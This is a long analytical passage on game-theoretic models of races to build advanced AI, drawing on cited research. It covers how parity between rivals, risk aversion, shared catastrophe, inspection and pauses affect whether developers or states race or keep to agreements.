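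A simple curve through the two figures sets the reward, as a percentage of world output, at one-fifth of the square of the lead in percentage points. On this curve, the first percentage point of lead brings 0.2% of world output and the eleventh brings 4.2%, so two rivals near a tie have little reason to hurry.

But small leads grow in a takeoff. If a lead of 1% doubled every six months, it would reach 16% after two years and, on the same curve, be worth about half of world output. A developer that expects a takeoff should care about what its lead will become, so the flat part of the curve gives it little reason to relax. The point about matching is also weaker than it looks, because a rival can match only the spending it knows about.

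Goldstein and Salib's footrace has a fixed prize and a finish line. In such a race, effort matters most when the runners are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues analyse this kind of race between two states by adding luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. A state's performance is its research capability minus its precautions. With luck added, the better performer is likely to win but no longer certain to.

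A developer's odds of winning are e^(m × its lead in performance), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A low m suits early research, when nobody knows what will work, and a high m suits later research, when the remaining steps are clear. Suppose a developer that races alone gains a lead of 0.14. Its probability of winning is about 0.6 if m is 3, 0.7 if m is 6, and 0.8 if m is 10. These probabilities are the three values of q in the table above. Cheating that does no harm to an agreement early in a race can therefore destroy it later.

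A step forward raises a state's chance of winning most when the two states are tied. If m is 10, gaining 0.14 adds 30 percentage points to that chance from a tie, but only half a point when the state is already 0.5 ahead. States that know they are tied therefore cut precautions sharply. Solving the equations for two equal states gives each a precaution level of 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1, where enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is. With enmity at 0.9, they take full precautions if m is 2. The level falls to 0.44 if m is 5 and to 0.22 if m is 10, which leaves a 78% chance of disaster.

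Openness about capabilities also has a good effect, because some states will learn that they are far apart. The state that is behind then has little to gain from cutting corners, and the leader can be careful with little risk of being overtaken. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer on balance than secrecy unless the race is very decisive. In their main illustration, secrecy becomes safer at m = 6.

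The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme he had been content to run slowly. In the missile race of the same years, Soviet capabilities were secret and Soviet leaders exaggerated them. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built its own quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The atomic bomb is an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and spending and secrecy had both increased.

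These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues class South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a race in which a capable leader is only slightly ahead, although South Africa was far behind both superpowers.

Economic models of patent races also support the claim about effort. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, showed in their main model that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also found that both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

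Laboratory results are more mixed. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of people choose no, low or high research effort in each round until someone reached a target and won a prize. Tied players tried hardest, then leaders, then followers, and races that started level wasted more money. But when Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model in *Racing with uncertainty*, investment mostly didn't vary with the gap between players as the model predicted. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were a long way behind.

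Theory and experiment support the view that equally strong rivals race hard more than the view that they have little to gain from racing. This does not refute Goldstein and Salib's main argument, because they compare racing with a truce, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues study how states behave once they are racing and leave agreements for future work.

### Whether parity helps an agreement last

The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues can also show what level states would gain from a truce. Let a state's own success be worth 1, its rival's success 0.1, and disaster 0. If m is 10, each of two equal states expects 0.12 from racing, and each would get 0.55 if both took full precautions. A state that cut its precautions while the other kept to the truce would get 0.72. If m is 5, the same three figures are 0.24, 0.55 and 0.61. The more decisive race makes the truce more valuable and also makes cheating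 more tempting. (These states are risk-neutral, so the gain comes entirely from avoiding disaster.)

That comparison keeps the two states equally strong and varies decisiveness. To see the effect of parity, we have to vary the gap in strength between them. Take two developers with square-root utility dividing a prize of 100 units, and suppose that a developer who races alone multiplies its odds of winning by a fixed amount, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. If the odds start even, multiplying them by 1.5 gives a q of 0.6, and multiplying them by 4 gives 0.8.

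| Stronger side's chance in an open race | Units needed for both to sign | Units needed for both to comply, odds × 1.5 | Units needed for both to comply, odds × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 72 | 128 |
| 70% | 58 | 76 | 121 |
| 90% | 82 | 89 | 104 |

Equal developers need the fewest units to sign the agreement, whether cheating brings a small or a large advantage. They also need the fewest to comply if the advantage is small, but the most if it is large. With a large advantage, two equal developers would need 128 units to comply, and there are only 100.

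A gap between the two sides doesn't make them keep the agreement when the gain from cheating is this large. At odds of 90 to 10 they are still 4 units short, and 100 units are enough only when the stronger side has more than about a 96% chance of winning, at which point there is very little left to bargain over. So when a small head start is decisive, parity raises both the value of a truce and the temptation to break it.

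An experiment by Silipo (2005), summarised by Kassab and Xie, fits this pattern. Players in a patent race could choose to research jointly or separately. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate at first than those who started at different points, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish, when being a step ahead is most likely to decide the race.

Some deals are easier when rivals are unequal. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a model by Stafford and Trager in which a leader shares some of its technology with a weaker rival, and the rival leaves the race in return. The leader has a reason to offer this only if it is far enough ahead. The bargain resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear power. Two equal developers can't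 make the same bargain, because neither would agree to drop out.

A joint laboratory would narrow the gap between its partners. Jensen and colleagues studied how narrowing such a gap affects safety when there is no agreement. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and their relative performance determines who is likely to win. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

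Jensen and colleagues compared making computing power cheaper for the weaker developer with doing so for the stronger one. If θ is low, helping the weaker developer is often better for safety, because both developers can then be careful, whereas helping the stronger one would push its rival to cut corners. If θ is high, helping the weaker developer brings the two closer together and both neglect safety, so helping the stronger one is better. At very high values, it is best to help neither. Jensen and colleagues think a high θ is probably more likely. If so, a joint laboratory that collapsed could leave the world in more danger than the unequal race it replaced.

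They also let developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. One might expect it to be safer to help the more worried developer, but under many assumptions it is better to help the less worried one. A reckless developer that falls behind cuts corners to catch up, while a worried one mostly doesn't. The result is different if the developers disagree about how difficult safety is. If one of them thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the other. (Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so they are regularities and not theorems.)

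A worried partner is therefore safer to have in a race but also easier to exploit. Its rival knows that the partner will be slow to retaliate by cutting corners, which makes cheating on the agreement more attractive.

### What inspection can change

Inspection lowers B's chance of winning by cheating. Suppose A discovers B's secret work in time with probability d and then resumes racing at even odds. B's chance of winning falls from q to (1 − d) × q + d × ½. If q is 0.8, a 31% chance of detection lowers it to 0.71, which is the value of half the prize to a square-root developer, so B no longer gains by cheating. A 59% chance of detection can deter even a developer that would be certain to win if undetected. A's threat to resume is believable because an even race is better for A than continuing to hold back.

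Inspection also reduces the trust required, because A loses less if B cheats. With q at 0.8 and a 90% chance of detection, A needs to be only about 14% sure that B will comply. Without inspection, even certainty would not have been enough. If A thinks B is as likely to cheat as to comply, the chance of detection has to be about 66% for restraint to be the better choice, roughly twice what deterrence alone requires.

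Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar figure in a more detailed model of a pause between two countries. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other does not respond, and 0.6 if it stays paused while the other advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, but a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter it. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so inspection makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee that two wary countries will choose it.

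Deterrence at this level gives little protection if a country misjudges its interests and cheats anyway, because it would get away with it 68% of the time. Monitoring also has to cost less than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint before paying for inspectors, 0.9 from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs. None of this gain comes from risk aversion over the prize, because each country expects half the control over the technology whether they pause or race. A risk-averse country would value a guaranteed half more than the uncertain outcome of a race, so it could afford more monitoring.

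Gan's main point is that monitoring gets harder as a pause goes on. The countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, so a secret project launched later would move faster. A country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later. The other side then has less time to notice, and the inspections needed for deterrence cost more. In the main example, they cost more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

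Near-equals have even less time. If the weaker country has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries also have equal AI, a secret advance puts the defector ahead at once. Monitoring then helps only if the defector needs a substantial lead before it can use its advantage. At Gan's baseline costs, an agreement between equals can't begin if a six-month lead is decisive, but it can last for about a year if a decisive lead takes 12 months. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these times are not forecasts. The finding that parity makes an agreement harder to keep depends less on those choices, and it counts against the argument that equally strong developers would cooperate.

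Goldstein and Salib are optimistic about inspection because they expect the most powerful systems to require large, conspicuous industrial facilities, and because they think inspectors need to be sure only about the very best models. If both countries know that the joint laboratory leads the world, it matters much less what other laboratories are doing. They cite New START, the nuclear treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's arsenals, as a precedent. Its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib see this as a reason to reduce other tensions, including those over Taiwan. The breakdown also gives reason to doubt that inspections would survive a crisis in which both sides most needed them.

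Inspections can also have a drawback that Gan leaves out. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. For example, an inspector who confirms that a data centre is idle may also learn how to attack it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that verification can steady the early stages of a race to artificial general intelligence but is most dangerous near the end. If the side that is behind learns that its rival is about to finish, it may deploy an unsafe system of its own before it loses everything. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the benefits, so that coming second is no longer a disaster. A joint laboratory would already share the benefits, and its inspectors would mainly have to look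 for rival projects outside it.

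## Catastrophe that would strike both sides

A developer that fears losing everything may deploy an unsafe system, and the resulting disaster could harm its rival as much as itself. This danger gives both sides a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on disliking gambles. Suppose again that the winner of an even race gets 100 units and the loser gets nothing, so that racing is worth 50 on average. If racing also brings a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each developer 100, the average falls to 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. A risk-neutral developer would then accept a safe, equal split that wasted up to 60% of the prize, whereas without the danger it would refuse one that wasted anything.

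The disaster matters to a risk-neutral developer only because it lowers the average payoff. A guaranteed loss of 30 for each side would have the same effect, leaving the winner with 70 and the loser with −30. If the winner instead got 150 and the loser got −50, the outcomes would be further apart but the average would still be 50. That would make the race less appealing to a risk-averse developer but no different to a risk-neutral one.

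Unlike risk aversion over the prize, shared danger also gives two developers a reason to slow down together. If slowing down removes the 20% chance of disaster and leaves the odds of winning even, it raises the average payoff from 20 back to 50.

### Two countries, two speeds

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out how large the danger has to be. Their model, published by the American research organisation RAND, has two equally capable countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safeguards. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. That country receives A, and the other receives B for adopting the technology later. (In this model the letters stand for payoffs, not for developers.)

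If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers loss of control over the system, its misuse to make weapons, and conflict between great powers.

With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, the average payoffs are as follows, with the row country's first.

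| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 60, 60 | 44 − c, 76 − c |
| Accelerate | 76 − c, 44 − c | 60 − c, 60 − c |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, and being first is worth 80 more than being second. The gain is therefore 16 before subtracting the cost c, or in general (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c is below 16, accelerating is the dominant strategy and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 16, each country does best by matching the other. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs have the same order as those in a stag hunt.

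The trust required in the second game also depends on c. A country should keep to the baseline only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above 16/c. If c is 20, it has to be 80% sure, but if c is 40, it only has to be 40% sure. Only the expected loss matters, so a 2% chance of losing 1,000 has the same effect as a certain loss of 20.

The gap between first and second place matters more here than the size of the prize. Raising B from 20 to 60, for instance by guaranteeing the second country access to the technology, halves the threshold from 16 to 8. With B still at 20, the threshold would double to 32 if acceleration were so effective that the slower country had only a 10% chance of being first.

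Even when both countries keep to the baseline, each still faces even odds of 100 or 20. The risk-aversion argument recommends replacing that gamble with a sure 60 each, which would take a further agreement to share the benefits. A country with square-root utility would value that further agreement at nearly 8 units. Risk aversion has little effect on the threshold, which would fall only from 16 to about 14 if both countries had square-root utility and treated c as a certain loss.

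*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the forces that push developers to race into impatience, the harm that a hazard does to others, and the contest for the prize. This example shows the last two. If c is 10 and one country accelerates alone, it gains 6 and its rival loses 26, a loss the accelerating country ignores. Of that 26, 16 comes from the rival's lower chance of being first and 10 from its share of the danger.

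Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the danger in the same way. Suppose one puts c at 40 and the other at 10. The second will accelerate whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will accelerate too, because by its own estimate it gets 20 by accelerating and only 4 by holding back. So a country's fear of disaster does not produce restraint unless its rival shares it. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to establish both common knowledge of the risks and ways to verify what each is doing.

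### How likely disaster must be to justify a halt

In RAND's model, AGI arrives whatever the countries do. If they can halt, the benchmark is today's world instead of an even race at a safer pace. Today's world has a value of 0 for both developers. A developer that builds alone is certain to be first, but its system causes a disaster with probability d, in which case both developers lose D. Otherwise, the builder gains W and the other developer loses L.

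Building alone is then worth (1 − d)W − dD on average. A developer that expects its rival to halt should also halt if this is negative, meaning d is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Below the threshold, an agreement to halt would break down even between developers that trusted each other completely.

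The loss from being beaten, L, doesn't appear in the formula because a developer can't be beaten by a rival that has halted. But L does affect how much a developer must trust its rival to halt. If disaster has a probability of 20% and is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that considers defeat as bad as winning is good has to be 44% sure that its rival will halt. A developer that considers defeat three times as bad has to be 62% sure.

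A safe joint project would be easier to sustain than a halt because each side would give up only part of the prize. If winning is worth 1 and a developer's share is worth s, the threshold becomes (1 − s)/(1 + D).

| Disaster compared with winning | Halt | Equal share, risk-neutral | Equal share, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 5% | 3% |
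| 99 times as bad | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Each figure is the chance of disaster above which a developer would keep an agreement that it expected its rival to keep. Here a developer that races alone always wins, so if disaster were impossible, risk aversion could never stop it from cheating. When disaster is possible, risk aversion lowers that threshold by about two fifths compared with the threshold for a risk-neutral developer with an equal share.

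The ratio in the first column is the weakest part of this argument, because not everyone would agree that extinction is far worse than any victory is good, even if that seems obvious. Someone who wants the future's resources to serve their own values may consider winning them as good as extinction is bad. An ageing executive who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may believe that a halt would lead to their own death. For such people, the threshold for a halt is closer to 50% than to 10%. Government leaders probably think less about life extension than the heads of AI companies do, although that may change if they start to take superintelligence seriously.

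The harm from losing, L, may also be small, because the winner might leave the loser alone and share most of its values. If L is 0 and disaster is as bad as winning is good, two equal developers prefer an even race to a halt as long as the chance of disaster is below one third. They are then in deadlock over a halt, although they may still want a joint project.

Katzke and Futerman take the opposite view of what winning is worth. They assume that states act above all to survive, and that being at a rival's mercy is as bad as extinction. Such a state would want superintelligence only to prevent a rival from getting it first. If the rival stays out, winning adds nothing to the state's security, so W is 0 and any chance of disaster makes halting the better reply. They adopt the assumption for the sake of argument, because American advocates of racing usually present racing as defence. A state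 that wanted to dominate would have a positive W, and halting would be its better reply only if the chance of disaster exceeded the threshold.

Katzke and Futerman also show why a state with these priorities might still build the system. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one, and a 20% chance of China building one if it held back. If it considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, building halves the probability of the worst outcome. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse the choice. They therefore think that verification could be useful even if it were far from perfect.

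### When the loss comes either way

If the rival will race anyway, the cost c in RAND's model does not affect a country's decision. Accelerating gives it 60 − c and holding back gives it 44 − c, so accelerating is better by 16 however bad the disaster is. Tan (2025) built a theory of the race around this point in *The Suicide Region*, an earlier draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

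In Tan's model, two risk-neutral states decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. The system is safe with probability π. A safe system is worth V, and the state that comes second receives a fraction S of that value. An unsafe system causes each state a loss of D.

Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better when the prize V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). With I at 1, π at 0.8 and S at 0, this threshold is 1.25. But if D is 100, deployment produces an expected loss unless the prize is above 26.25. Tan calls the range between those two values the suicide region, where each state expects to lose by deploying but would still rather deploy than follow. The later version of the paper claims that the cancellation also holds with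 more than two players.

The result depends on what happens when a state waits. Tan's follower always sees its rival deploy, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would wait as well, a state that waited would suffer no loss, and it should deploy only if the prize were above 26.25. Tan uses this second comparison for a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds its fire survives, and finds that the scale of destruction deters a first strike. Tan treats AI differently because the loser of the AI race would be unable to retaliate. That removes one deterrent, but fear of disaster would still restrain a rival that expected others to wait.

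Tan concludes that even a serious accident would do little to slow the race, because D cancels out whatever its size. In RAND's model, an accident could have a large effect. If it raised both countries' estimate of c from 10 to 40, it would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The two conclusions follow from different assumptions about whether developers treat their rival's deployment as certain.

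A loss that falls only on the leader would not cancel out. Tan therefore suggests making the developer that deploys first privately liable for a disaster, for example through money held in escrow. When the winner takes everything, the liability has to be as large as D to raise the threshold from 1.25 to 26.25. Tan's printed formula for the minimum liability gives zero in this case, which is inconsistent with the two thresholds. After a disaster of that size, nobody might be left to collect the money, so the developer would have to put it up beforehand, which few developers could do.

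Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose a state believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. This gives it a second reason to be first, which Tan calls the saviour premium, equal to D × (0.8 − 0.75). If D is 10, the smallest prize that justifies moving first falls from 1.25 to about 0.63. If D is 20 or more, the state would deploy even with no prize. Two equally capable developers can each believe that their own system is safer, although they can't both be right. A developer that trusted its rival's safeguards more than its own would have a reason to let the rival go first.

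### Cutting corners by degrees

In RAND's model, accelerating is a single large step that brings the whole danger. Armstrong and colleagues let teams reduce their precautions by any amount, which makes the danger a weaker deterrent.

In their model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Disaster is therefore 1/e times as bad as a rival's success, and the two are equally bad when enmity is 1.

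In one case, two teams know they have exactly equal capability, and enmity is only 0.01, so disaster is a hundred times as bad as defeat. If both take full precautions, each has an expected payoff of 0.995. Either team could then make certain of winning by cutting its precautions very slightly, which would raise its expected payoff to almost 1 at almost no extra risk. The other team then has the same reason to cut slightly further, and this continues until neither takes any precautions, even though the resulting disaster is worth 0 to both. The same happens with any enmity above zero.

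This extreme outcome occurs only if the smallest difference in performance can decide the race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, which adds luck, the same two teams would take full precautions unless the race were extraordinarily decisive. Cutting precautions slightly would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning, and for teams with such low enmity that isn't worth the added danger.

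The risk of disaster also depends on what teams know about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that don't know anyone's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The following probabilities of disaster come from their formulas for two teams, each with a capability between 0 and 0.5.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
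|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing are equals in that each has an even chance of winning. They are the safest of the three and respond most strongly to lower enmity. Developers who learn that they are exactly level are in the most dangerous position. The effect of equality therefore depends on whether it comes from shared ignorance or from a close race that both can observe.

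Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. In their model, this works without any agreement on safety. But their range for enmity stops at 1, so it leaves out developers who would rather have a disaster than see their rival succeed.

Companies face a similar choice over how to divide their resources between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, examines this choice. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter, and the danger rises. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster.

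So far, the result resembles Tan's. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. The results differ because the firms in their model adjust to one another, whereas Tan's follower faces just as much danger if it waits. Because firms adjust to one another, some competition can also make the race safer. A publicly funded project that put safety first would add a competitor, but it could encourage the private firms to be more careful.

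Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that restricting computing power can backfire. When there are only a few firms, giving them more resources may make development safer, since they can spend more on safety without falling behind. Two equally strong developers are close to this case, so limiting their resources would not necessarily replace an agreement between them.

### Pausing while the rival races

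In the argument so far, a developer that holds back alone against a determined rival gains no safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which holding back alone does improve safety. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down, but it might still win, and win safely.

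Winning safely is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −C. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a winner-takes-all race W is 1, so a state that loses safely gets 0. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that it is uncertain.

In the main example, W is 1. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of a safe win to 69.5% but creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. Racing is then better than pausing only if C is below about 1.6, in which case the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

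Pausing is much less attractive if the rival races. A state that pauses then has only an 18.2% chance of winning, compared with a 42.5% chance of a safe win if it races too. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to 12.3%, because the state would take full precautions if it won. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 2.7 points, which is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9. Above that value, pausing is the dominant strategy and neither state needs to trust the other. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt. At a C of 4, for example, a state should pause if it is more than 31% sure that its rival will.

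The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. These are the results at equal capability for the three cases that Roussel and colleagues illustrate.

| Winner's advantage, W | Uncertainty, σ | C above which pausing is the best reply to a pause | C above which pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

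Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, however, one state always wins, and a higher σ only makes the winner depend more on luck. Racing is then a less reliable way to win, so a pause is easier to sustain.

They also describe a race as the dominant outcome when states are nearly equal, but their formulas only partly support this. If one state is far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning, a mutual pause holds only if C is above 2.8, compared with 1.6 between equals, because the state that is behind has more to gain from cutting corners. Yet mutual racing stops being an equilibrium once C is above 4.3, compared with 8.9 between equals, because the leader would rather pause than take the risk. Parity therefore makes a pause possible at a lower level of danger but also makes a race harder to escape. When C is between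 1.6 and 8.9, what equal states do depends on what each expects of the other.

### Stepping aside

Dropping out of the race can be better than racing if it allows the rival to slow down. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −1. Two developers racing have a 50% chance of causing a disaster, but a developer left on its own has only a 10% chance. Racing is worth 0.5 × ½ − 0.5 = −0.25 to each developer, while dropping out is worth −0.1. A developer that expects its rival to continue should therefore drop out, even though it then cannot win.

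RAND's model has no such case, because the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues mention this among the model's limitations. If their other numbers stay the same, a country's best response to the other's acceleration is not to accelerate, provided the cost when both accelerate exceeds the cost when only one does by more than 16.

Even if the danger falls when one side drops out, the two sides may not reach an agreement. In the example with a 50% danger, suppose a safe joint project would be worth 0.5 to each developer. If its rival holds back, a developer can get 0.8 by going ahead alone, so it will not settle for 0.5. Each wants to be the one that continues, but would drop out if it were sure that the other wouldn't. Game theorists call this chicken, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves first.

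Equal strength is a disadvantage in a game of chicken because neither developer is the obvious one to yield. If neither knows what the other intends, there is an equilibrium in which each holds back with probability one third. Both then race 44% of the time, which is the worst outcome for both. Paying the developer that yields, most obviously with a share of the prize, would help. A promise made in advance could also settle who yields. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to success and to assist it instead.

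Stepping aside is also pointless if the rival doesn't slow down. The rival might doubt that the other developer has stopped, or it might fear a third competitor. The danger then stays near 50%, and the developer that stepped aside has given up its chance of winning.

### Slowing down as the danger grows

Real developers can change speed as they go and see how their rivals respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research progresses at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

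Suppose safety progresses at half of full speed, and disasters occur at a constant rate whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. An advance in a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 2, and an equal advance by its rival lowers them at a rate of 1.

| Disaster rate | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and keeping pace with safety |
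| Above 1 | Keeping pace with safety, but not a policy of always racing |

The lower limit is the extra growth in profits that two firms get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. If the disaster rate is below that, restraint costs them more than it saves. The upper limit is the growth that a leading firm gives up by slowing down alone while its rival races to catch up. If the disaster rate is above that, the leader would slow down even if its rival didn't respond, so neither firm can count on the other to race regardless.

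With a disaster rate of 0.9 and the discount rate from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, each unit of current profit gives a firm a total value of 0.40 if both firms keep pace with safety and about 0.34 if both race. The firms could still end up racing, as in a stag hunt. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so a firm that slows down alone gains only if it is ahead. If the two are level and only one slows down, it loses ground without making anyone safer.

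The disaster in this model is much milder than extinction, because it ends the firms' profits and the firms don't count any other harm. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms also cared about losses to society, restraint would be easier to sustain. In their model, even selfish, risk-neutral firms could hold back if the danger to their own business were high enough.

Faster progress on safety favours restraint, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. If safety progressed at 90% of full speed in the same example, the two limits would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Patient firms may also be more willing to hold back if the danger rises as they get further ahead of safety, because they give more weight to the later, riskier part of a race.

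Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain when the disaster rate is in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh study firms whose new systems stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment, which lets a firm build up a lead before its rival can react. In the example with a disaster rate of 0.9, restraint (keeping pace with safety) is an equilibrium only if this delay is short. The delay is too long if a firm racing in secret could raise its profits more than about 84% above their level under restraint before its rival's response took effect. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, restraint does not last even with full openness.

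## Reasons for joint action besides risk and catastrophe

Two developers can gain from holding back even if the technology is perfectly safe and neither minds gambling, because racing is expensive. Economists often study this with a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If A spends x and B spends y on a prize of 100, A's average payoff is

100 × x/(x + y) − x

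A gains by spending another unit as long as this adds more than one unit to its expected winnings. When both sides spend x, another unit adds 25/x, so both stop at 25, a quarter of the prize. Each then nets 25 on average, half of what it would get from an equal split with no spending. Most of the spending doesn't change the odds, which are even whether each side spends 25 or 5.

In this contest, even a risk-neutral developer would accept an equal split that wasted up to half the prize. Racing also wastes the most when the developers are equally strong. If each unit A spends counts for as much as four of B's, both spend 16, and the race uses up 32 of the 100 units instead of 50.

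Saving effort is a reason for the two developers to slow down as well as to share, because if both cut their spending equally, their odds of winning stay the same. But if they agree on any level below 25, each would do better by secretly spending more.

| Agreed spending by each | Each gets if both comply | Best spending for a cheat | The cheat gets | The other side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | just above 0 | almost 100 | almost 0 |
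| 5 | 45 | 17 | 60 | 17 |
| 16 | 34 | 24 | 36 | 24 |

All three agreements are prisoner's dilemmas, but the temptation to cheat shrinks quickly as the agreement gets milder. If two developers agreed to spend 16, each would gain 9 and could gain only 2 more by cheating, so even weak enforcement might be enough to prevent it.

The contest model treats all spending as waste, which is too pessimistic about research. Companies that compete on price would all be better off if they stopped, but their customers wouldn't be. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), uses this example to distinguish between collusion at the public's expense and agreements that protect the public. If two AI companies agreed to spend less on research, customers might lose better products, and an antitrust authority might object.

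Splitting the prize may also use up resources. Long and Vousden (1987), in *Risk-Averse Rent Seeking with Shared Rents*, modelled players who spend resources to get a larger share of a divisible prize, such as licences to import goods under a quota. Partners in a joint laboratory could similarly spend a good deal fighting over budgets and control.

### Whether cautious rivals spend less

Risk aversion affects effort in two opposite ways. Sahm (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Prudence in Contests*, compares effort to lottery tickets. A cautious player may buy fewer tickets because the money is certain to be spent and the prize might not be won. But each ticket also lowers the chance of losing, so a cautious player may instead buy more.

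*Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games* (Konrad and Schlesinger, 1997) shows that theory doesn't settle whether risk aversion makes rivals spend more or less on winning. But risk aversion always reduces spending on making the prize bigger, because a bigger prize widens the gap between winning and losing and so increases the risk.

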